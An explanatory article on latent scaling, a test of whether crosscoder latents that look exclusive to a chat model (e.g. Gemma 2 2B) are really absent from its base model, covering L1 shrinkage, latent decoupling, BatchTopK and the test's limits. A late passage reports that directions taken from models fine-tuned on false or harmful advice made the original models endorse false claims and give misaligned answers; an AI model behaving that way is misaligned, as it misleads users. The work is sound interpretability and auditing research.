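# Latent scaling: a test of whether a crosscoder's chat-only latents are really specific to the chat model

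## Chat-only latents and how L1 training produces false ones

Latent scaling is a test for concepts that seem to exist only in a chat model. It measures how strongly each one is represented in the base model that the chat model was built from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and found that most of the apparently chat-only concepts in a standard comparison of two Google models were also present in the base model.

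### Activations, sparse dictionaries and crosscoders

A base model is a language model pretrained to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations to produce a chat model. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so its effects on the model's internals should be limited. Researchers in model diffing try to study those effects directly, without first explaining the whole model. This is useful for safety work because fine-tuning often introduces unwelcome habits, such as flattering the user.

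An activation h is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or part of a word). Minder and colleagues' main experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 entries. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model can represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, because the concepts' directions can overlap as long as few of the concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions. It learns a dictionary of latents, each with a direction d and a strength f(x) on each input x, and reconstructs each activation by adding up the directions of a few active latents, each multiplied by its strength.

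Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the method at the AI company Anthropic to several layers or several models at once. For a base model and its chat version, their crosscoder works as follows. Both models read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations at the same layer into one strength per latent:

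f_j(x) = ReLU( e_j^base · h^base(x) + e_j^chat · h^chat(x) + b_j )

Here e_j^base and e_j^chat are learned encoder vectors, b_j is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths, but with a separate set of directions for each model:

h̃^base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + b^base

h̃^chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^chat + b^chat

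If a latent for refusing requests has strength 5 on some token, it has strength 5 for both models. Only its decoder directions and their lengths can differ between the models. The reconstruction error is the part of each model's activation that the sum fails to reproduce, which is ε^base = h^base − h̃^base for the base model and likewise for the chat model.

Training has to keep these errors small while keeping most latents silent. The number of active latents, known as L0, gives no gradient to train on, so the usual substitute is an L1 penalty on the total amount of activity. Minder and colleagues write the loss of the L1 crosscoder as

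L(x) = ½‖ε^base(x)‖ + ½‖ε^chat(x)‖ + μ Σ_j f_j(x) ( ‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖ )

where μ sets the price of activity. Lindsey and colleagues square the two errors and use the same kind of penalty. The decoder norms have to appear in it. Without them, training could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction as it was and cut the penalty in half.

### The relative norm difference

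Since the two models share a latent's strength, the lengths of its two decoder vectors are the natural place to look for a difference between them. Minder and colleagues put the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δnorm(j) = ½ ( 1 + ( ‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖ ) / max( ‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖ ) )

They call a latent chat-only if its Δnorm is between 0.9 and 1.0, base-only if it is between 0 and 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Latents with values between these ranges get no label. A chat-only latent's base decoder is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder, while a shared latent's shorter decoder is at least four fifths as long as the other. These cut-offs do not apply to every paper. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, divides the base norm by the sum of both norms, so a latent exclusive to the base model scores 1.

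Lindsey and colleagues used relative norms to compare Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer and found three distinct clusters, one of shared latents and one exclusive to each model. Each exclusive cluster had between four and five thousand latents. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, as reported in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Their dictionary had 16,384 latents, of which about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model.

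A base decoder norm of zero seemed to show that fine-tuning had created the concept. A latent's activation is shared by both models, so a base decoder vector of length zero means the latent adds nothing to the base reconstruction. If the base model had represented the concept, the reasoning went, training would have lengthened that vector to reduce the base reconstruction error. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) recall in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that this seemed a principled way to find out what fine-tuning adds.

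An early reason to doubt exclusive latents was that Lindsey and colleagues reported that most of theirs were not immediately interpretable. This does not by itself show that the latents are false, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, offered a different explanation. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoders but reduces the error in two models, so when dictionary space is limited it brings twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. An exclusive latent therefore has to cover several unrelated things to bring enough benefit to be learned. In their comparisons, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and the researchers reproduced this pattern in synthetic data with known concepts.

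That account is based on the assumption that these latents really are exclusive to the chat model, which Minder and colleagues questioned. A concept that only the chat model uses will end up with a base norm near zero, but the norm can be near zero for other reasons. They identified two ways the L1 loss can produce a zero base norm for a concept that the base model also has.

### Complete shrinkage

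In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a latent's base decoder because the concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. A simplified case shows the mechanism. Take a single latent, fix its strength at 1, set μ to 0.5 and square the errors, as Lindsey and colleagues do, keeping the factor of ½. Suppose the concept has size 1 in the chat activations and size 0.4 in the base activations. The loss now splits into one part for each model. Where the concept has size c, training looks for the decoder norm n that minimises

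½(c − n)² + 0.5n

The loss is smallest at n = c − 0.5, or at zero if c is below 0.5, so the chat decoder gets a norm of 0.5 and the base decoder a norm of 0. Rebuilding the base concept in full would add a penalty of 0.2 to the loss, while ignoring it adds an error of only 0.08. Δnorm is therefore exactly 1, the score of a pure chat-only latent, even though the base model carries the concept at 40% of its size in the chat model.

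A smaller gap between the two models can also make a latent look chat-only. If the concept's size in the base model is 0.6, the base norm is 0.1, a fifth of the chat norm, and Δnorm is 0.9, which still counts as chat-only. For weak concepts, a very small gap is enough. Sizes of 0.55 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model give norms of 0.05 and 0. In every such case, the missing part of the concept stays in the base model's reconstruction error, where a test can look for it.

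This pressure towards zero comes from a deliberate choice in the loss. A crosscoder is almost the same as a sparse autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end, but that autoencoder would penalise the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖d^base‖² + ‖d^chat‖²). In the example above, that penalty shortens both decoders in proportion, to about 0.54 and 0.21. Δnorm is then 0.8, the same value that the true sizes of 1 and 0.4 would give, so the latent is not labelled chat-only. The crosscoder instead adds the two norms, so the penalty for each extra unit of base decoder norm stays the same however short that decoder already is. Lindsey and colleagues recommended the joint version only where finding features specific to one layer or model does not matter, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues state that summing the norms encourages exclusive latents. Summing makes model-specific latents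 stand out, but it also makes some latents look model-specific when they are not.

### Latent decoupling

The second artifact, latent decoupling, leaves no gap in the base reconstruction. The base model also represents the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there through other latents. The latent that represents the concept in the chat model is not needed for the base reconstruction, so its base decoder is near zero.

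Minder and colleagues show that the L1 loss does not favor one shared latent over a pair of model-specific latents for the same concept. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models and appears on some token with strength 2. One shared latent reconstructs it with a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by μ. If twin latents replace it, one with only a chat decoder and one with only a base decoder, both active at strength 2, the reconstructions are identical and the penalty is again 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4.

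A real concept may be only partly shared between the models, with each using it in some contexts where the other does not. Suppose a concept appears on ten tokens, always at strength 2. It appears in both models on six tokens, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on two. A faithful dictionary would have three latents, one for each of these cases. A decoupled dictionary has two, one that is active whenever the concept appears in the chat model and one that is active whenever it appears in the base model.

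| Where the concept appears | L1 penalty, faithful | L1 penalty, decoupled | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models (6 tokens) | 24 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Chat model alone (2 tokens) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Base model alone (2 tokens) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 32 | 10 | 16 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both versions, but the decoupled one uses one fewer dictionary entry, which is an advantage when entries are scarce. Its chat latent has a Δnorm of 1, which marks it as chat-only, yet the base model also represents the concept on six of the eight tokens where the latent fires.

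Decoupling creates twins, one base-only latent and one chat-only, so it should produce about equal numbers of each. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers in Anthropic's models, and they reproduced the pattern with synthetic concepts that rarely fired in both models at once. But Kissane and colleagues counted 225 of one kind and 60 of the other in Gemma, so decoupling cannot be the only cause there. Minder and colleagues looked for twins directly in their own crosscoder and found some.

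### Counting active latents

The two dictionaries in the table differ only in the number of active latents, which BatchTopK controls. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the method for ordinary sparse autoencoders. For a batch of n inputs, training keeps the n × k highest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, so an input may use more or fewer than k latents as long as the average is k. In the crosscoder version, Minder and colleagues rank latents by f_j(x)(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖). The L1 loss penalises this same quantity, but BatchTopK uses it only to select which latents stay active. The BatchTopK loss consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

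This loss doesn't reward a shorter decoder, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. In the earlier example, the best norms are the true sizes, 1 and 0.4, and Δnorm is 0.8. Decoupling is also discouraged, because the twins take up two places in the budget instead of one on each token where both models have the concept. The twins also rank lower, since each scores 2 and the shared latent scores 4. If the cutoff for the batch is 3, the shared latent stays and both twins drop out.

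BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, and so is selected over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. They tried to remove the bias by selecting the top latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and no more latents that were really specific to the chat model. Some of the bias therefore seems to protect against decoupling, although Dumas and colleagues warn that a concept has to be unusually important to the chat model to get its own latent, and that the crosscoder may miss subtler differences. Later projects have largely accepted this bias. Kassem and colleagues chose BatchTopK over L1 explicitly to avoid shrinkage and decoupling, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026)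 uses BatchTopK with k = 200 to compare models from different developers.

A new sparsity rule neither fixes an existing L1 crosscoder nor shows which of its chat-only latents are false. For existing crosscoders, Minder and colleagues drew on an earlier fix for sparse autoencoders. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) had shown that in a simple case the L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder underestimate every feature by the same constant amount and removes features weaker than that amount. The same effect occurs in Lasso regression, which also uses an L1 penalty. In five of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, the autoencoders' reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the real activations.

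As a remedy, Wright and Sharkey gave each feature its own multiplier, placed between the encoder and decoder. They trained these multipliers with the penalty switched off and the encoder frozen, so each feature fired where it had before and only the size of its activation could change. The multipliers alone reduced the squared reconstruction error by about 6%. Latent scaling uses the same kind of multiplier as a measurement. It keeps a latent's firing pattern and chat direction fixed, and fits the multiplier that best matches them to the base model's activations.

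## How latent scaling is computed and read

### Fitting the scaling coefficient

The test starts from one chat-only latent j. Its strengths on a large sample of tokens stay fixed, and so does its chat direction d_j^chat, or d for short. The only free quantity is a multiplier β, the scaling coefficient. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an earlier version of the paper that introduced the test, choose the β that minimises

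Σ_i ‖ β f_i d − y_i ‖²

where f_i is the latent's strength on token i and y_i is a target vector for that token. In the simplest version, the targets are one model's activations. If the base model carries the concept, a scaled copy of the latent explains part of the base activations and β is clearly above zero. If the base model lacks the concept, β should be close to zero.

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown. Expanding the square gives

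β² ‖d‖² Σ_i f_i² − 2β Σ_i f_i (d · y_i) + Σ_i ‖y_i‖²

which is a parabola in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

β = Σ_i f_i (d · y_i) / ( ‖d‖² Σ_i f_i² )

Dumas and colleagues write the same solution in matrix form. With the strengths collected in a vector f and the targets in the rows of a matrix Y, it becomes

β = dᵀ(Yᵀf) / ( ‖f‖² ‖d‖² )

Tokens where the latent doesn't fire have f_i = 0 and drop out of both sums, so β depends only on tokens where it fires, and those where it fires strongly have the most weight. The targets affect β only through d · y_i, their projection onto the chat direction, so anything a model represents orthogonally to d has no effect.

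Minder and colleagues interpret the coefficient with a simplified case in which both the latent and the concept are either on or off. Suppose the latent fires with the same strength on n tokens, and the model carries the concept on k of them, at c times the size that the latent's own contribution has. The formula then reduces to

β = c × k/n

so β is the size of the concept multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent fires. The decoupled chat latent in the earlier ten-token example fired on eight tokens. The base model had the concept on six of these, at full size, so β for the base activations is 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. The two factors cannot be read off separately. A β of 0.5 fits a concept that is present every time at half size, and it equally fits a concept that is present half the time at full size.

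### Why the test uses a ratio

On its own, β is hard to interpret because it is measured in units of the latent's chat decoder, which L1 training also shortens. In the earlier example of complete shrinkage, the concept had size 1 in the chat activations and 0.4 in the base activations, but the penalty left the chat decoder with a norm of only 0.5. β is therefore 0.8 for the base model and 2 for the chat model. Someone who saw only the base figure would conclude that the concept is almost as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Dividing the base β by the chat β gives the true ratio, 0.4.

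The test therefore uses the scaling ratio

ν = β^base / β^chat

The length of the decoder and the effect of some of the latent's mistakes cancel out of this ratio. Suppose a latent fires on ten tokens, and the concept is present at full size on eight of them in the chat model and on six in the base model. The coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6, both lowered by the two tokens on which the latent fired wrongly. The ratio is 0.75, the same as for a latent that fires only on the eight correct tokens.

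A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models share it. The ratio for a shared concept can still be below 1. Minder and colleagues observed that Gemma's chat model has larger activation norms and amplifies representations it shares with the base model, which lowers the ratio.

The calculation requires only a direction, its strength on each token and activations from two models, so it can be done without a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues also applied it to two sparse autoencoders. One was trained on the chat model alone, so it has no base decoder and therefore no relative norm difference. The other was trained on the difference between the two models' activations. They used the ratio on raw activations, labelled latents with a ν of at most 0.3 as chat-only, and also ran some comparisons with a looser limit of 0.6.

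### Separating shrinkage from decoupling

A ν of 0.7 is good reason to doubt a chat-only label, but it leaves the cause open. In complete shrinkage the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, while in latent decoupling it ends up in the reconstruction, supplied by other latents. Minder and colleagues therefore fit β separately to these two parts of the activations, for each model. This gives four coefficients and two ratios:

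| Ratio | Target for the base coefficient | Target for the chat coefficient | Artifact that a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction ratio ν^r | h̃^base | h̃^chat | Latent decoupling |
| Error ratio ν^ε | ε^base + f_j d_j^base | ε^chat + f_j d_j^chat | Complete shrinkage |

The error targets are the reconstruction errors the crosscoder would have without latent j, computed by adding the latent's contribution, f_j d, back to the actual errors. Adding it back matters most for the chat model. If the crosscoder reconstructs a concept well, little of it is left in the chat error, and without this step the ratio would divide by a number close to zero. The step adds exactly 1 to the chat coefficient, so β^{ε,chat} should be about 1 for a latent that reconstructs its concept well.

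For the base model, the same step changes nothing if the base decoder is zero. At the edge of the chat-only range, where the base decoder is a fifth as long as the chat decoder, it adds at most 0.2 to the coefficient. For a shared latent, it makes a large difference because both models' error targets then include the latent's contribution. This makes ν^ε high, as it should be for a concept both models have.

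The paper's appendices contain two misprints. The glossary gives ε^base as the chat activation minus the base activation, and the formulas for the error targets have the wrong sign on the decoder constant b. The main text defines the error correctly.

The two base coefficients are connected to the coefficient for the raw activations. The target appears only once in the formula for β, in the numerator, and only in the first power. The coefficient for a sum of two targets is therefore the sum of their coefficients. Since every activation is its reconstruction plus its plain error,

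β(h^base) = β(h̃^base) + β(ε^base)

If latent j has a base decoder of zero, the plain base error and the base error target are the same, so the two base coefficients add up to the raw base coefficient. The two chat coefficients add up to the raw chat coefficient plus 1, because both chat targets include latent j's contribution.

An example with two tokens shows how the split works. Let d have length 1 and let the latent's strengths be f = (2, 1), so that ‖f‖² = 5. The chat activations have projections of 2 and 1 onto d, all due to latent j, and the crosscoder reconstructs them perfectly. Each chat coefficient is then (2 × 2 + 1 × 1)/5 = 1. The base activations have projections of 1.4 and 0.7, so the base coefficient is (2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.7)/5 = 0.7 and ν is also 0.7. The latent's base decoder is zero, so its Δnorm is 1.

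The projections of 1.4 and 0.7 can be divided between reconstruction and error in many ways, two of which are:

| | Base reconstruction along d | Base error along d | ν^r | ν^ε | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (0.4, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 | Complete shrinkage |
| Case B | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | Latent decoupling |

In case A, the reconstruction misses most of the base model's share of the concept. A longer base decoder for latent j would have captured it. Fitting β^{ε,base} amounts to giving the latent a base decoder that points along d and adjusting its length. In case B, other latents already reconstruct most of the concept in the base model, so latent j would add little. The raw ratio is 0.7 in both cases.

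The two ratios add up to ν here only because all the chat coefficients equal 1. In the shrinkage example with sizes of 1 and 0.4, the error target for the chat model contains both the half of the concept that latent j supplied and the missing half, so the chat coefficient is 2. The base coefficient is 0.8, so ν^ε is 0.8/2 = 0.4.

### The pass rule

A chat-only latent passes the test, and counts as chat-specific, if

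ν^r < 0.5 and ν^ε < 0.2

The limit for the reconstruction ratio is looser because even a truly chat-specific latent usually has a ν^r above zero. Other latents fire on the same tokens, and their directions are rarely exactly perpendicular to d. Suppose a shared latent always fires with latent j at the same strength, and in both models its direction has the same length as d and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with d. It adds 0.3 to both reconstruction coefficients. If latent j has no counterpart in the base model, the coefficients are 0.3 for the base model and 1.3 for the chat model, so ν^r is 0.23. The error target does not include what other latents reconstruct, so ν^ε should be close to zero for a chat-specific latent.

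There is no theoretical threshold above which a reconstruction ratio is too high, so Minder and colleagues used the shared latents as a reference. Shared latents should have high values for both ratios, and a chat-only latent whose ν^r is similar to theirs is probably affected by decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, 18% of the chat-only latents had a ν^r within the range that covers the central 95% of shared latents, and 3.5% were within the central 50%. The 95% range is wide, so a latent near its lower end may still be mostly specific to the chat model. Because these cut-offs are a choice, Minder and colleagues also compared crosscoders by counting the latents for which both ratios were below a common threshold, using a range of thresholds.

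Two latents from the L1 crosscoder illustrate the rule. One responds to requests for information beyond the model's knowledge or capabilities. It passes easily, with a ν^r of 0.243 and a ν^ε of 0.043. The other responds to complex ethical questions. It fails because its ν^r of 0.590 is too high, although its ν^ε of 0.197 is just inside the limit. Δnorm ranks the two in the opposite order, with 0.945 for the latent that passes and 0.964 for the one that fails.

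*Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, presents the test as a way to detect affected latents and filter them out. Such a filter has to deal with latents that have negative coefficients, because they would otherwise pass the rule. A negative base coefficient means that, on the tokens where the latent fires, the base target points on balance away from d. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues removed 46 with a negative reconstruction coefficient and one with a negative error coefficient. Most of these latents never fired strongly, and scaling them improved the fit only slightly. The researchers suspect they result from complicated interactions between latents.

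Latents that pass often have values slightly below zero. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, a latent that fires on requests for harmful instructions has a ν^ε of −0.01 and a ν^r of 0.22, and Minder and colleagues list it as chat-specific.

### Checking the ratios against the fit

A ratio can be misleading when both coefficients are tiny. Coefficients of 0.02 and 0.03 give a ratio of 0.67, which looks like strong evidence of sharing, but such a latent explains almost nothing in either model. Minder and colleagues therefore checked the L1 crosscoder and found that its ν values correlate with how much the fitted coefficients improve the reconstruction.

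Some of this agreement follows from the algebra. Putting the best β back into the sum of squares shows that the fit lowers the squared error by

β² ‖f‖² ‖d‖²

The strengths and the direction are the same for both models, so the base model's improvement divided by the chat model's is always ν². In case A above, the latent lowers the squared error by 1.25 on the base error target and by 5 on the chat error target, which gives 0.25, the square of the error ratio of 0.5. The check is therefore useful mainly for confirming that high ratios go with real improvements in the fit, and is not independent evidence that a latent with a low ratio represents a concept that fine-tuning introduced.

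### Data and computing cost

For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues computed the coefficients on 50 million tokens of web text and chat conversations. The formula needs only two running sums for each latent and target, one of f_i² and one of f_i (d · y_i), so the targets for all the tokens don't have to be stored at once. The researchers estimate that computing the coefficients takes about 6 hours per crosscoder on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Training a crosscoder took about 10 hours on the older A100, and collecting the activations took another 8 hours per model on an H100.

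Larger models require more compute. The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about three times as many parameters, took two and a half to three times as much compute overall. For this model, Minder and colleagues cut the sample for the coefficients to 10 million tokens to save compute. A smaller sample most affects the coefficients of latents that rarely fire, because they then depend on very few tokens.

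## What the test assumes and what it cannot show

A low scaling ratio means that the base model's activations contain little along a latent's chat direction on the tokens where the latent fires. Concluding that the base model lacks the latent's concept requires further assumptions. Minder and colleagues discuss some of these, and others follow from the formula for β.

### The same direction and the same text

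The test assumes that a concept has the same direction in both models, because β depends only on the part of the activations that lies along the chat direction d. If fine-tuning rotates the concept's direction, the base coefficient shrinks in proportion to the cosine similarity between the old and new directions.

A latent can pass the test even though both models have its concept, if they represent it in different directions. Suppose the concept is at full size in both models, but the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.4. If other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model, ν^r is 0.4 and the latent passes. For a full-size concept, the directions must differ by more than 60 degrees for this to happen. If the concept is only 60% as large in the base model, about 34 degrees is enough.

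A crosscoder can represent a concept as a shared latent even if its direction differs between the two models, because each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model. The test has a problem when shrinkage or decoupling has removed the base decoder direction, since only the chat direction is left to test.

Minder and colleagues measured how well the two decoder directions of shared latents align. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents have a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. These figures are reassuring for shared latents but are little evidence about chat-only ones, whose base decoders are too short to have a meaningful direction. The alignment also depends on how the crosscoder was trained. In the variant that Kassem and colleagues developed, most latents have decoders of about equal length in the two models, yet the cosine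 similarities centre near 0.2. Latent scaling would give many of those latents low ratios, even though they count as shared by their norms.

The test also assumes that the same text is a fair input for both models. Chat text contains template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and about 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on them. In the Llama models, the base and chat versions have very different input vectors for some of these markers, so Minder and colleagues replaced those markers with ordinary text such as a row of hash signs. Otherwise, a latent could pass just because the base model processes the marker differently.

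### Models without common coordinates

The assumption about directions fails completely between models of different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose activations have 2,880 entries, with a DeepSeek model whose activations have 4,096. The product d · y is undefined for vectors of different lengths. Even if the lengths matched, the entries in one model's activations would not correspond to those in the other's.

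Their alternative, the exclusivity score, compares how a direction affects each model's behavior. They train a linear map, with a constant term, from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They then steer the first model with a latent's decoder vector and the second with the mapped version, adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. Both models answer three open prompts, such as "Tell me something", at eleven steering strengths. Another language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a latent whose effect does not transfer at all scores 5.

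Jiralerspong and Bricken computed the score for latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the 500 with the most extreme decoder norms for each model. On average, these norms fall within the range that Minder and colleagues would call exclusive to one model. Many of the latents still scored 1, so norms can be misleading under BatchTopK too, at least between unrelated models.

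The exclusivity score would make a shared concept look exclusive if the map were poor, and it can only be used for latents with a clear steering effect. The researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand and describe the score as a proxy.

### One latent at a time, without centring

The formula fits each latent separately, so β also includes what other latents contribute along d on the same tokens. The loose limit for ν^r allows for overlap that raises the ratio of a chat-specific latent, but overlap can also lower the ratio of a latent that should fail. Suppose that, without overlap, a latent would have reconstruction coefficients of 0.6 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, and would therefore fail. If a shared latent that always fires with it contributes −0.3 along d in both models, the ratio becomes 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the latent passes.

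Fitting all the latents together would separate their contributions, but the reconstruction ratio would no longer reliably detect latent decoupling, in which a base-only latent reconstructs the chat-only latent's concept in the base model. A joint fit could attribute the whole concept to the base-only latent and give the chat-only latent a base coefficient of zero. Fitting the chat-only latent separately detects the concept in the base model because the base-only latent is left out of the fit.

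Minder and colleagues also do not subtract the average activation before fitting, so a constant offset along d changes β, most of all for latents that fire weakly. For example, if d has length 1, the latent always fires at strength 2, and both models' reconstructions have a constant part of size 0.5 along d, then the constant part adds 0.25 to both coefficients if it points in the same direction as d and subtracts 0.25 if it points the opposite way.

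| Base and chat coefficients without the offset | ν^r without it | Change to both coefficients | ν^r with it | Effect on the 0.5 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 1 | 0.45 | +0.25 | 0.56 | A pass becomes a fail |
| 0.60 and 1 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.47 | A fail becomes a pass |

The error ratio should be affected less, because its targets leave out the decoder constants, which account for much of the average activation. Subtracting the same constants from the reconstructions would remove this part of the offset from ν^r too.

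### Verdicts near the cut-offs

Errors of this size matter because many latents lie close to the limits. The latent for complex ethical questions has a ν^r of 0.59, which fails the pass rule but passes under the limit that Minder and colleagues use to compare several pairs of models, where they count a latent as false only above 0.6. They also list it among interpretable chat-specific latents, while noting that its ratios are not particularly low.

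This latent's ratios are fairly low for the L1 crosscoder. Among the 3,176 chat-only latents, it has the 404th-lowest error ratio and the 901st-lowest reconstruction ratio. The number of latents with both ratios below the same limit rises from 201 at 0.4 to 982 at 0.6, so a count of chat-specific latents means little unless the limit is given. Whether a latent is interpretable does not show which limit is right. A base model may well represent ethical questions too, so a latent can have a clear meaning and still be right to exclude as not specific to the chat model.

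### Why passing does not make a concept new

Minder and colleagues cannot distinguish concepts learned in chat-tuning from existing concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts, which they describe as a significant limitation. Latent scaling does not help because tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing to the formula for β, so β is unaffected by the base model's use of the concept on those tokens.

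Suppose a base model represents refusal when a character in a story turns down a request, and the chat model also represents it when a user asks for something harmful. A latent that fires only on harmful requests will have a base coefficient near zero and pass the test, even though the chat model is using a concept from the base model in a new context.

A chat-only latent can pass the test even though the base model has almost exactly the same direction. The L1 crosscoder contains likely examples. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents are active mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs they almost never fire strongly together. The researchers conclude that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them differently.

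The test's result also depends on how the dictionary divides contexts among latents. Suppose the chat model uses a concept on ten tokens, and the base model uses it with the same strength on five of them. A single latent covering all ten tokens has a ratio of 0.5. If the dictionary has a separate latent for the five tokens where only the chat model uses the concept, that latent has a ratio of 0. Dumas and colleagues point out that a crosscoder will learn such separate latents, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model makes reused concepts hard to detect.

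Steering experiments give another reason for caution. Kassem and colleagues compared models fine-tuned towards one narrow behavior, such as believing a false fact, with the models they came from. They then steered the original models with directions found in the comparison. In one case, the fine-tuned model had been trained on false baking advice. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the claim when steered. Directions from models trained on harmful advice also made the original models give misaligned answers. The effect was weak for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, where steering the original model mostly produced more talk about animals in general.

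Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful-advice result as a sign that the capability was already present but normally inactive. But steering alone shows only that the later layers respond to a direction when researchers add it. The original model may never produce that direction on ordinary text. The researchers also chose their latents by decoder norm, so the experiment does not show how latents that pass latent scaling would behave.

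Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly distinguish a representation from a concept. They found a direction in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but they do not conclude that Llama lacks the concept. A low scaling ratio supports an even narrower claim, because it describes one direction on one set of tokens.

### Concepts that never get a latent

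Latent scaling can test only the latents that a dictionary contains. Because BatchTopK favors shared latents, a real difference between the models may have no latent of its own, in which case the test cannot detect it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken studied this bias in synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models, and randomly transformed the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. All the crosscoders they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it usually produced more false positives too. They accept the extra false positives in safety audits because later checks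 can remove them but cannot recover a missed feature. Latent scaling could be one such check when comparing a base model with its chat version, although their design struggled in preliminary comparisons of such pairs.

The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes little. Kassem and colleagues tested crosscoders on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and counted a success if at least one latent both controlled the trained behavior and fired on related text. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four models with k = 400 and on four or five with k = 200 (the paper is inconsistent). Their own variant, which adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations and reserves 80% of its latents for non-shared features, succeeded on all ten.

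The latents that training finds also depend on the random seed. When Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated their training with different seeds, the broad feature for Communist Party alignment appeared every time, but narrower features on topics such as Taiwan appeared only in some runs. A missing latent is therefore only weak evidence that the models do not differ.

### Latent scaling without a crosscoder

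Candidates for the test can also come from other dictionaries. Dumas and colleagues tried two sparse autoencoders, one trained on chat activations and one on activation differences. Both gave interpretable latents and many more chat-specific ones than the crosscoder. Their chat-specific latents fired about as often as shared ones, whereas the crosscoder's fired unusually often.

The difference dictionary also captured more of what changes the model's behavior. The KL gap is the shift in the chat model's predictions when its later layers run on base activations. The dictionary's full reconstruction closed 88% of this gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, which means that much of the relevant information lay outside its latents.

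The difference dictionary kept its advantage when Dumas and colleagues used only latents with low scaling ratios. With limits of 0.3 and 0.6, it closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and the chat dictionary closed around 10% to 20%. Part of this advantage could come from the larger number of latents that qualified. But that number does not fully explain it, because a difference dictionary with only 2,304 latents still closed 37% and 55% of the gap.

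The ratio needs more care on a difference dictionary, because selecting low ratios finds what fine-tuning added or strengthened but misses what it suppressed. If fine-tuning weakens a concept from size 1 to size 0.4, the latent for that change has a ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. If fine-tuning removes the concept, the chat coefficient approaches zero and the ratio has no stable value.

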